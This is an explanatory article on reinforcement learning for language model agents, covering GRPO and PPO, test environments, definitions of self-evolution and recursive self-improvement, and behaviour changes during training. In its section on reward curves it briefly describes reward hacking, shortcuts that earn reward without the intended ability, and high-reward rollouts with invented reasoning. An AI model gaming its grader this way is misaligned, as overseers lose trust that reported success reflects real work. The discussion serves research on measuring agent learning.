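# Self-evolution in language model agents trained by reinforcement learning: what agents learn and how to measure it

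## How does reinforcement learning train a language model agent?

A language model agent is a large language model that acts over several turns in an environment, such as a puzzle, a web shop or a search engine, and receives an observation after each action. The model only produces text. A program around it, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, turns that text into actions and returns the results as text.

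Reinforcement learning trains the agent on its own attempts. The agent tries a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. Nobody has to demonstrate the task. Because the agent produces its own training material, researchers often call this self-evolution or self-improvement. Scores on the training tasks usually go up, at least for a while, but it is much harder to establish what the agent has learned.

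A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, including its observations, reasoning, actions and reward. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over what to write or do next. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study, even if its developers had already tuned it to follow instructions. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point in training. A verifiable reward is computed by a rule or program, for example by comparing an answer with the correct one or running a test suite.

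### One training step

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, ran the training loop at a scale small enough to follow by hand. They trained Qwen2.5 models, an open family from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion parameters on simple symbolic tasks and 3 billion on a shopping task. One round goes like this:

1. The trainer samples eight starting positions, for instance eight puzzle boards.
2. The current model attempts each board 16 times, which makes 128 rollouts. It samples its words at random from its own distribution, so the attempts differ. Each attempt has at most five turns and ten actions, and at every turn the model writes some reasoning before it acts.
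3. The environment adds up the reward for each rollout. A response in the wrong format costs 0.1.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of the text in the better rollouts and lowers it for the worse ones. With 32 rollouts to a batch, this takes four weight updates.
5. The updated model produces the next 128 rollouts, and the cycle repeats up to 200 times.

The last step affects how well agents learn. When Wang and colleagues reused one set of rollouts for five or ten updates in a row, agents learned more slowly and generalised worse, because the later updates trained them on the behaviour of an earlier version of the model.

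Larger runs follow the same procedure. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for mathematical reasoning, uses a 32-billion-parameter model and samples 16 responses to each of 512 problems per round. Most controlled studies of agents use models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and most use Qwen models, so their results may not hold for the largest systems.

A rollout mixes text the model wrote with text from its environment, and the training algorithm has to distinguish the two. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a search agent that writes each query between two markers. The harness then halts generation, runs the query, pastes the retrieved passages into the transcript and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches its limit on actions. The retrieved passages become part of the rollout, but *Search-R1* computes the update only over the text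 the model wrote.

### The agent's task as a decision process

The standard formal description is a Markov decision process, $\mathcal{M} = \{S, A, P\}$. $S$ is the set of states the environment can be in, $A$ the set of actions, and $P$ the rule by which the environment responds. At turn $t$ the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, draws an action given the current state and the history so far, and the environment answers with a reward and a new state:

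$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, \tau_{<t}), \qquad (r_t, s_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

After at most $K$ turns this leaves a trajectory $\tau = \{s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, \dots, s_K\}$.

Agents rarely see the whole state. A household robot, for example, cannot see inside a closed drawer. Papers such as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives only an observation $o_t$ and chooses its action from the history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$. For a language model, that history is the text in its context window.

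Earlier reinforcement learning on language models was a degenerate case of this, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, point out: one prompt, one response, and the episode ends. Training then maximises the expected reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Agent training maximises the expected reward of a whole trajectory:

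$$J_{\text{single}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x, y)], \qquad J_{\text{agent}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

The formulas look alike, but in the second one, what the agent sees later depends partly on its earlier actions and partly on chance. An early mistake can make the agent fail even if its next five actions are sensible. The reward often arrives only at the end, with no indication of which actions led to it.

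To climb $J_{\text{agent}}$, the algorithm follows the policy gradient, which Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The policy gradient update makes every action in a trajectory more probable in proportion to the trajectory's reward. The environment's own probabilities do not depend on the model's parameters $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient, and training does not need a differentiable model of the environment. However, the gradient estimate is very noisy, and a reward of 0.6 might be excellent on one task and poor on another. Training therefore usually subtracts a baseline, the expected reward, from the actual reward. The difference is called the advantage.

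### Where the baseline comes from: PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, usually takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come from a given point. With language models the critic is typically about as large as the policy, which costs a great deal of memory. It is also hard to train when only the last word of a response receives a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO runs a group of $G$ rollouts on the same task and uses their average as the baseline:

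$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R(\tau_i) - \text{mean}(R(\tau_1), \dots, R(\tau_G))}{\text{std}(R(\tau_1), \dots, R(\tau_G))}$$

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task, of which two succeed with reward 1 and six fail with reward 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$ for a success and $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$ for a failure. Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so a mistake in a successful attempt gets the same positive weight as the move that solved the task.

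| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large push and so does a rare failure. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the task. (The formula then divides zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a tool-using mathematics agent, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid this.)

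GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward therefore learns mostly from tasks the model already sometimes solves. If an agent solves a task one time in four, about 90% of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures. If it solves the task one time in a hundred, only about 8% of groups will contain any success. *DAPO* discards groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 (*Learning from Hard Prompts*, 2026). Adding this filter as the last of several changes raised *DAPO*'s score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%.

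When rewards are finer than pass or fail, dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in reward count as much as the difference between success and failure. For example, if a puzzle subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each move, and eight attempts fail, four after ten moves and four after five, the rewards from moves are −1.0 and −0.5. The advantages are then −1 and +1, the same as if half the attempts had solved the puzzle, so training pushes the agent to give up sooner as strongly as it would push it toward a solution.

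### Clipping, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus

Three further devices restrain the update. PPO and GRPO both track the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that produced the rollout. For each token they maximise

$$\min\big[\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1 - \varepsilon, 1 + \varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the objective stops improving once the token has become 20% more probable. This removes the incentive to raise the probability further, but it puts no hard limit on the ratio, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes. Clipping still makes a large difference. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping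 and −0.39 with no restraint.

The KL penalty penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model, often the base model. It is named for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is the only term in the objective that pulls the agent back towards its earlier behaviour. *DeepSeekMath* used it with a weight of 0.04. *DAPO* dropped it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, and *AgentMath* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also leave it out. Wang and colleagues kept a light penalty in their basic runs and removed it in a stabilised version.

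Entropy measures how varied the model's outputs are. An entropy bonus slightly rewards the policy for varied outputs so that it keeps exploring. Wang and colleagues gave this bonus a weight of 0.001. Many researchers also track entropy, alongside reward, to judge whether a run is healthy, but *RAGEN-2* (2026) warns that an agent's reasoning can stay varied while no longer depending on the task. Some runs do collapse, and high entropy alone doesn't rule this out.

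### The environments that recur

Five test environments account for much of the evidence.

- Sokoban is a grid puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. It cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Wang and colleagues' version, finishing earns 10 points, each box on a target earns 1, each box off target costs 1, and every action costs 0.1.
- FrozenLake is a grid with holes and slippery ice. A move goes in the intended direction only one time in three and otherwise slips sideways. Reaching the goal earns 1, anything else 0.
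- WebShop, from Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests. The agent searches, clicks and buys, and a program scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by the share of requested attributes, options and price limit that it meets, with a deduction for the wrong type of product.
- ALFWorld, from Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, sets household tasks of six types, such as heating an object and putting it away, which agents can carry out in text. It has separate test sets for rooms the agent has seen in training and rooms it has not.
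- Search question answering gives the agent a factual question and a search engine. Jin and colleagues reward only an exact match between the final answer and the reference answer.

### What a rising reward curve leaves open

In a typical plot of a successful run, average reward rises over training. The plot shows how much reward the agent collected on the training tasks, which is only a proxy for the ability those tasks were meant to require.

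An agent can take a shortcut, which means earning reward without the intended ability. In WebShop, Yao and colleagues tested a fixed rule that pastes the whole request into the search box and buys the first result without choosing any options. The rule's average reward was 45.6 out of 100, but it met the request in full only 9.6% of the time. If an agent started with a lower score and drifted towards this rule during training, its average reward would rise. Having the agent write out its reasoning does not reliably prevent shortcuts, since Wang and colleagues found rollouts that earned high reward with incoherent or invented reasoning.

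Even a real rise in average success doesn't show whether the agent can do new tasks. If average success rises from 25% to 75%, the agent may have gone from solving every task one time in four to solving each three times in four, or from always solving a quarter of the tasks to always solving three quarters of them. The success curve is the same in both cases, but only in the second can the agent do tasks that it never did before. The curve also doesn't show how well the learning transfers to other environments. Xi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, and its success there rose from 13% to 92%, while its success on four other environments rose by about 5 points on average.

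So several explanations compete for any given curve, and more than one may be true of the same run:

- The agent has acquired an ability that the base model lacked.
- It does more reliably what the base model could already do some of the time. Researchers try to separate this from a new ability with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds.
- It has fitted itself to one environment, with its particular commands and layouts, and the gain disappears in a held-out environment, one used only for testing.
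- The base model had met the test problems or their answers in earlier training data, which is known as contamination, and reinforcement learning drew them out.
- The base model knew the answers but wrote them in a form the grader rejected, and training fixed the form.
- The agent has found a way to exploit the grader or the environment instead of doing the task, which is reward hacking.

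## What does it mean for an agent to improve itself?

Wang and colleagues call the training loop described above self-evolution. Other researchers use the word for an agent that keeps notes between tasks while its weights stay fixed, or for one that edits its own source code. "Self-improvement" also has no settled meaning. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for changes to a model through data and training, and uses "self-evolving" for agents that mainly adapt while in use. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) defines a self-improving agent as one that gets better at a particular task by scoring its own candidate actions, and a self-evolving agent as one that adapts across many tasks and may change its weights. Wang and colleagues' agents would be self-improving under the first definition but not the second, because an outside program scores them.

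These usages all describe lasting improvement driven by the agent's own experience, but they differ in how much of the process the agent has to carry out.

### Weights and scaffolding

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent at step $t$ as a pair:

$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

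As before, $\theta_t$ stands for the weights. The scaffolding $\Sigma_t$ is another name for the harness and consists of prompts $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and control logic $g$. The step $t$ counts updates to the agent, not turns within a task. Self-improvement is then an update of the form

$$\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}\big(\mathcal{A}_{1:t},\ \mathcal{E}(\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t}; \Sigma_t, \mathcal{C}_t)\big)$$

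The agent runs in a task context $\mathcal{C}_t$. This run, $\mathcal{E}$, produces a learning signal, such as scored rollouts, critiques or proposed edits, and the rule $\mathcal{U}$ turns that signal into a lasting change. Anything that disappears when the task ends, like a scratch plan, isn't part of the pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$, so it doesn't count as self-improvement. In Wang and colleagues' runs, $\mathcal{U}$ is PPO or GRPO, which changes $\theta$ but not $\Sigma$. When an agent rewrites only its own prompt, $\Sigma$ changes instead.

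Ren and colleagues consider the process self-induced because the agent's own policy determines what data it learns from. The formula does not require the agent to own $\mathcal{U}$ or choose $\mathcal{C}_t$, and they allow an external optimiser and a rule-based grader.

Training can also move experience from an agent's scaffolding into its weights. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent use the web to research questions, and had a different model, DeepSeek-V4, summarise the rollouts as written lessons. They trained the agent to behave without the lessons as it did with them, and repeated the cycle. When the lessons kept the details of particular tasks, the first round helped, but after further rounds the agent did worse than before any training. About three quarters of those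 lessons named a specific web address or domain. The gains from lessons that stated general principles lasted better.

Surveys divide the field in different ways. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, ask four questions:

- What evolves: the model, its context, its tools or the architecture that connects them.
- When it evolves: during a task or between tasks.
- How it evolves: through rewards, by imitating demonstrations, or by selection within a population of agents.
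- Where it evolves: in general use or in one domain, such as coding or medicine.

Ren and colleagues divide methods first by whether $\theta$ or $\Sigma$ changes and then by the source of the signal. When the weights change, the signal can come from the model's own examples, its own evaluations or experience in an environment. Neither survey has a main division based on who or what writes the tasks, although much of the argument about the word "self" is about that.

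### Five meanings of self-evolution

| Sense | What changes | Who supplies the tasks | Who supplies the reward | The agent's own part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from its own rollouts | Weights | People | A program people wrote | The attempts |
| Writing its own tasks | Weights | The agent, in an environment and format people chose | Usually a program that checks answers | Attempts and tasks |
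| Producing its own reward | Weights | Usually people | The agent, or other agents in training | Attempts and grades |
| Storing memories or skills | Memory or skill library | People, usually | The environment or the agent's own judgement | Attempts and lessons |
| Rewriting its own code or tools | Tools, prompts, control code | People, usually through a benchmark | Usually the benchmark score | Attempts and edits |

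Wang and colleagues' work is a clear example of the first sense. People built the puzzles, wrote the reward and set the number of rounds, and the agent attempted the puzzles.

An agent that writes its own tasks takes over more of the loop. In *AgentEvolver* (2025), the model probes an environment to find out what is possible there and turns its discoveries into tasks. The Self-Challenging Agent, which Gao and colleagues describe, alternates between writing problems as executable code and solving them, and then trains on the successful solutions. People still design the two roles and the environment. (Whether training on such tasks keeps working is a separate question.)

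Agents can also grade each other. *CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained four agents built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. For each question, one agent proposes a solution, an agent criticises it, and an agent gives the solution a score $s$ from 1 to 3. The solver receives $(s-1)/2$ and the critic receives $1-(s-1)/2$, so the critic gains only when the solver loses. The reward uses no answer key, but the 2,000 training questions came from existing datasets in mathematics, coding and science. Working alone, the trained agents beat the untrained ones by at most 2.2 percentage points on any benchmark.

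An agent can improve without changing its weights by storing memories and skills. In Reflexion (2023), an agent writes a comment on a failed attempt and reads it before the next one. Voyager (2023) saves successful programs as skills for later use. Other agents edit the code that runs them. Gödel Agent modifies its own implementation, and Live-SWE-agent writes new tools for itself while it repairs software. These agents decide what to edit, but people usually choose the benchmark that determines which edits are kept.

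### From board games to language agents

The idea of a self-improving program is much older than language models. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 changed its play in response to results. By 2017, game programs were learning by playing against themselves, which gave them an opponent that improved as they did. The rules determined the winner, so nobody had to label anything.

Most language tasks have no such referee, so STaR, a training method from 2022, checks the model's answers against known ones instead. The model writes out its reasoning for each question and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. For questions it got wrong, it is given the answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

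In *AgentGym*, Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to agents and called it self-evolution. They assembled 14 environments and first trained an agent to imitate 6,130 successful trajectories from crowd workers and stronger models. The agent then alternated between attempting tasks, including some outside the imitation data, and training on its attempts, weighted by reward. Each round of training also included the original demonstrations. They avoided standard reinforcement learning because they judged it too compute-intensive and unstable for long tasks.

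A year later, Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to instruction-tuned models. Also in 2025, *R-Zero* trained a proposer and a solver together without a supplied set of questions, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) extended that design to search agents that act over several turns. Xue and colleagues describe a general move towards reinforcement learning, but work on coding agents has not followed it. Of the 75 methods from 2026 in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 69 mainly change memory, skills, tools or program structure, and only six mainly change weights.

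### Retained, reused and shown to help

Zhou and colleagues propose a demanding definition for coding agents. The change must affect the agent and not just the program it is writing, and it must come from the agent's own experience. The agent must retain the change and use it in later work. Finally, a comparison with the agent before the update, under similar conditions, must show that the later work improved. They write the expected gain as

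$$\Delta J_t = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(\mathcal{A}_{t+1}, q; B) - s(\mathcal{A}_t, q; B)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of tasks on which the update should help, $B$ is a budget common to both agents and $s$ is the score on a task $q$.

Learning from rollouts meets the first requirements almost automatically, because training changes the weights and every later action uses them. The last requirement is harder, and a rising training curve doesn't meet it. If an agent writes its own tasks, they may get harder or easier as it trains, so success rates from different rounds are not comparable without a fixed outside test. If the agent also produces its own reward, the test needs an outside grader too.

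An agent with a memory system may store a lesson and never retrieve it, or retrieve it and act as it would have anyway. Zhou and colleagues cite CTIM-Rover, which added memories from past tasks to a software-repair agent and did not beat the same agent without them, probably because irrelevant memories distracted it. Gains from retrying a task are also hard to attribute to memory, because a second try raises the chance of success even without it. If an agent solves a task 40% of the time, two independent tries will include a success 64% of the time. A Reflexion-style agent that reached 60% by its second try would therefore have shown no benefit from its notes.

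When agents rewrite their own code, the main risk is that selection makes them look better than they are. If a system generates many versions and keeps the one with the best benchmark score, some of the gain may come from luck or from fitting that benchmark. To find out how much of the gain is real, researchers need to test the selected version on new tasks and compare it with the unmodified agent given an equal budget.

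### Does training on human-built tasks deserve the word?

In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, Jiang (2026) counts an agent as improving itself only if, besides attempting tasks, it does at least one of three other jobs in the learning loop: choosing tasks, scoring attempts or writing the update. Jiang calls a system in which the agent does none of these a "fixed loop". The survey covers agents that handle images, video or physical actions, but the test works equally well for text.

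Wang and colleagues' training is a fixed loop by this test. Jiang does not count normalising rewards within a group, as GRPO does, or discarding uninformative groups after the fact, as Wang and colleagues' stabilised version does, as self-evolution. A sampler that gave more rollouts to tasks the agent had recently failed would count. The test is precise, but it is a poor measure of autonomy because a few lines of sampling code could turn a fixed loop into a self-evolving one while people still supplied every task and the grader.

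Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a harsher criticism in *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*. They call current research on self-evolving agents "largely an illusion" because improvement stops once people remove the rewards and instructions. They extend the criticism to proposer–solver systems because people design the workflow. Their agent instead explores an unfamiliar website before it has any task there, writes a guide to the site, and consults the guide when tasks arrive. This raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's success rate on a set of web questions from 22% to 41%.

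The agent explores without a reward, but Zhang and colleagues used one to train it to explore. They scored each guide by how much it raised success on training questions. The training used 600 questions with known answers about 20 websites, and it began with demonstrations from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their method moves human supervision to an earlier stage, so their own objection to such supervision applies to the training that produced the agent.

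Gao and colleagues use the term more broadly and list Wang and colleagues' system among self-evolving agents. They treat full autonomy as an aspiration and place methods on a scale from "proto-evolution" to "strong self-evolution". The best argument for this broad usage is that an agent's behaviour shapes its own training data. Unlike fixed demonstrations, rollouts change with the agent, so an agent with a bad habit can fill its next training batch with more examples of that habit.

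But the same is true of Samuel's checkers program, and Ren and colleagues decline to call that program fully self-improving because its learning algorithm was fixed. GRPO, the algorithm in Wang and colleagues' runs, is also fixed, so "self" describes only where their data came from, not who directed the training.

The choice of word affects what a study has to measure. In the broad sense, the claim is that the trained agent outperforms the base model, which researchers can test by comparing the two on held-out tasks. To show that the agent's own choices caused the gain, the study also needs a comparison with a fixed loop that has the same budget, such as one in which people supply the tasks that the agent would otherwise write. A still stronger claim is that the agent has become better at improving. Researchers can test this by applying an early and a late version of the improvement procedure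 to the same starting agent, with equal budgets, and comparing the results. A run in which GRPO never changes cannot support this claim, no matter how much the reward increases.

Few studies test whether a system gets better at improving itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that each improvement should help produce further ones. Of these studies, 60% evaluated the system on tasks that they had not used to select changes, but only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the whole improvement loop. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, four compared earlier and later procedures from identical starting points at equal budgets.

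### Agents that do AI research

An AI system that does AI research is a different case, because the improvement may end up in another system. Automated AI research accounts for 139 of the 1,250 papers surveyed in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026). Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, according to an Anthropic essay the survey cites. Writing that code can speed up AI development without changing Claude's weights. By contrast, reinforcement learning changes a Sokoban agent's weights, but the agent has no part in designing the learning algorithm.

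Feedback also takes far more time and compute to get in research. A program can check a puzzle or an answer almost at once, but testing one proposal for a better language model can take a full training run. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) therefore trains a model on predicted gains and uses a few real runs to calibrate the predictions.

The two kinds of work would combine if a system used its research to build a better researcher, which then did the same. Chen, Wang and Qu reserve the term "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change the criteria or mechanisms by which they improve. Nearly all the papers they survey concern improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. Reinforcement learning on tasks and rewards that people wrote is also improvement of this kind.

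## Which behaviours appear or fade during training?

Researchers track how an agent's behaviour changes during training by counting events such as searches, turns, tests and self-correcting phrases in rollouts from early and late checkpoints. By the end of training, agents usually use tools and check their work more often, but they don't always take more turns. In most of these studies, the behaviour was already present at the start, and training changed how often it occurred.

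### Searches and tool calls

Agents that seldom use a tool at first tend to use it more as training goes on. In *ToRL* (2025), which trains models to write and run code while they reason, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in a similar way and tested every saved checkpoint on problems from a mathematics competition. By the end of training, nearly 98% of responses contained code, and the code was almost five times as long as at the start. The responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, probably because code replaced calculations the model had been writing out.

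Search agents show a similar rise. Jin and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model made more valid search calls as training went on. Its response length fell sharply for the first 100 steps, as it dropped filler words, and then rose as it searched more. Part of that later rise comes from retrieved passages, which count towards the length. *ReSearch* (2025) also reports a steady increase in searches per rollout. Neither agent had to discover searching on its own. Jin and colleagues, for example, told the model in its prompt how to call the search engine and that it could search any number of times.

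Whether a behaviour becomes more or less common during training can depend on how common it was at the start. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) followed two variants of a mathematics model. Code use fell from 4.4 blocks per response to about 3.5 in one variant and rose from 1.9 to about 2.7 in the other. Researchers who trained only one variant could have concluded that reinforcement learning increases code use or that it decreases it, depending on which they chose.

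### More turns or fewer

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to repair software. With the OpenHands harness, its attempts grew from 46.6 turns to 83.1 and its responses from 43,500 tokens to 90,900, while the text per turn grew by only 17%. Training the same model on the same tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, lengthened its responses much less, from 41,000 tokens to 51,000.

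Whether attempts get longer or shorter during training also depends on the task. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on 5,545 coding tasks and compared early and late checkpoints on benchmarks outside the training set. Attempts at repairing existing software grew from 37.3 turns to 50.1, but attempts at building whole programs shrank from 155.1 to 122.8. Individual attempts don't always follow the average. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), mean turns rose from 40.5 to 53.3 after reinforcement learning, yet in 8 of 30 before-and-after pairs the trained agent made fewer tool calls or left a shorter trace. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a customer-service task that took the base model 56 turns and the trained model 28. The base model had understood the cancellation rules but kept passing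 the wrong arguments to its tools. This is a single example, so it can't show how common the change was.

Extra turns are not always productive. In the OpenHands run, the agent solved 68.6% of test tasks, up from 63.8%, but it also used up its budget repeating itself on 5.4% of them, up from 1.6%. *WebCoder* (2026), which trains agents to build web interfaces, counts a tool call as redundant if it repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and nothing has changed in between. On one type of task, redundant calls became more common as reward declined.

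The number of turns an agent takes also depends on the limit set during training. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained separate 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agents with limits between 10 and 80 turns. On AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, success within eight attempts rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 to 60% with a limit of 30, then levelled off. On a function-calling benchmark, it levelled off from a limit of about 20. A high limit can also reduce performance. On the function-calling benchmark, agents trained with a limit of 50 averaged 60.4%, compared with 66.9% for those trained with a limit of 15, and the 50-turn training was unstable. AgentGym-RL, a 2025 study, had already found that starting with a large limit led to redundant reasoning and unproductive actions, so it raised the limit on a fixed schedule.

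Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the limit $K$ after each training step, using the lengths of recent successful attempts:

$$K_{t+1} = 0.9\,K_t + 0.1\,(P_{90} + 10)$$

Here $P_{90}$ is the length within which 90% of those successes finished. If the limit is 15 and $P_{90}$ is 12, the target is 22 and the new limit is 15.7. Whether the limit started at 10 or 50, it settled in the range where success had levelled off. On AppWorld, the 7-billion-parameter agent trained this way averaged 39.5%, against 36% to 37% for agents trained on schedules that only raise the limit. The difference was larger at 14 billion parameters, where the agent averaged 77.9%, against 67.5% for the better of those schedules.

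### Checking, correcting and planning

Checking is easier to measure in coding agents than in free text, because a program can count their actions. Du and colleagues used fixed rules to scan 420 attempts from the start of the OpenHands run and 420 from the end. Attempts grew from an average of 46.6 turns to 83.1, which gave the agent more chances to show any given behaviour at least once. If each turn had the same independent chance of showing a behaviour, one found in a share $p$ of the early attempts would appear in $1-(1-p)^{83.1/46.6}$ of the late ones. The last column applies this rough calculation to their figures.

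| Behaviour, at least once per attempt | Early | Late | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file it has edited | 73.6% | 98.1% | 91% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% | 97% |
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% | 12% |

Only rereading increased more than expected from the extra length. The calculation is crude, because turns are not independent, but it shows why a study should report rates per turn as well as per attempt. Recovery from errors hardly changed. Among attempts in which a command failed, the share that still solved the task went from 63.9% to 66.8%. Malformed tool calls fell from 1.07% of all calls to 0.15%, and on the test tasks the agent edited the wrong file half as often.

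Ye and colleagues found that the number of distinct checking commands run after the last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53 per attempt. They also found that, among attempts at the same task from the same checkpoint, those in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). This correlation does not show that checking causes success, since an agent may be more likely to write a check when it has a nearly working solution.

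Planning is harder to count, so Ye and colleagues used two indirect measures. The first is how many distinct files or searches an agent requests before its first edit, which rose from 27.2 to 40.1. Attempts with more of this exploration were not measurably more successful (a difference of 0.7 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 3.7). The second is how much of the agent's code had already appeared in its reasoning. They sampled 16-character fragments of the code and looked for each one in the earlier reasoning, and the share found rose from 36% to 63%. Agents were therefore drafting more of their code before writing it to a file, but this doesn't establish that they were choosing between approaches or planning several steps ahead.

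Counts of self-correcting language are less reliable. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, self-correction phrases rose from 0.63 to 1.14 per attempt, an increase of 81%, but the agent was also writing more messages, and per message the increase was about 38%. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) reports "emergent" self-checking with code and measures it by asking GPT-4o whether each piece of code was meant to verify an earlier answer, so the result depends on GPT-4o's judgement. Sometimes the reflective words are not even the model's. When Jin and colleagues' search agent produces an invalid action, the harness inserts the line "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." into the transcript, and a careless keyword search would count it as self-correction. Words and actions can also diverge, as *WebCoder* found when it compared how much its agents wrote about inspecting their work with how often they used inspection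 tools. (Whether agents act on their written reasoning is a question of its own.)

### The "aha moment"

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning produces reflection comes from DeepSeek's early 2025 report on its R1 model. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a base model, with rewards for correct answers and correct format and no worked demonstrations. The model's responses grew longer over training. At an intermediate checkpoint, one response broke off in the middle of an algebra problem with the phrase "aha moment" and then went back over the earlier steps. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that a model could develop such strategies from reward alone.

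Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which R1-Zero was trained, already produced reflective passages before this training, as did Qwen2.5 base models. R1-Zero produced them more often, but its responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. They also found that responses might lengthen simply because the original GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its length. A long wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which favours longer wrong answers whether or not they contain useful reflection.

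The two sets of observations are compatible. Reflection became more common in R1-Zero, as DeepSeek reported, because the reward amplified a behaviour the base model already had.

The same caution applies to agents. Feng and colleagues also report an "aha moment", in which their model corrects its code after seeing an error. But before reinforcement learning, they had fine-tuned the model on worked solutions that contained code and its output. This raised its competition score from 26.7% to 40.9%, so the effect of reinforcement learning should be measured against the fine-tuned model. Such behaviour may begin even earlier, during pretraining. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) used software repairs to test checkpoints from successive stages of pretraining. After a stage that added agent trajectories to the training data, models edited source files on their own in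 43% of attempts and actively tested their work in 66%.

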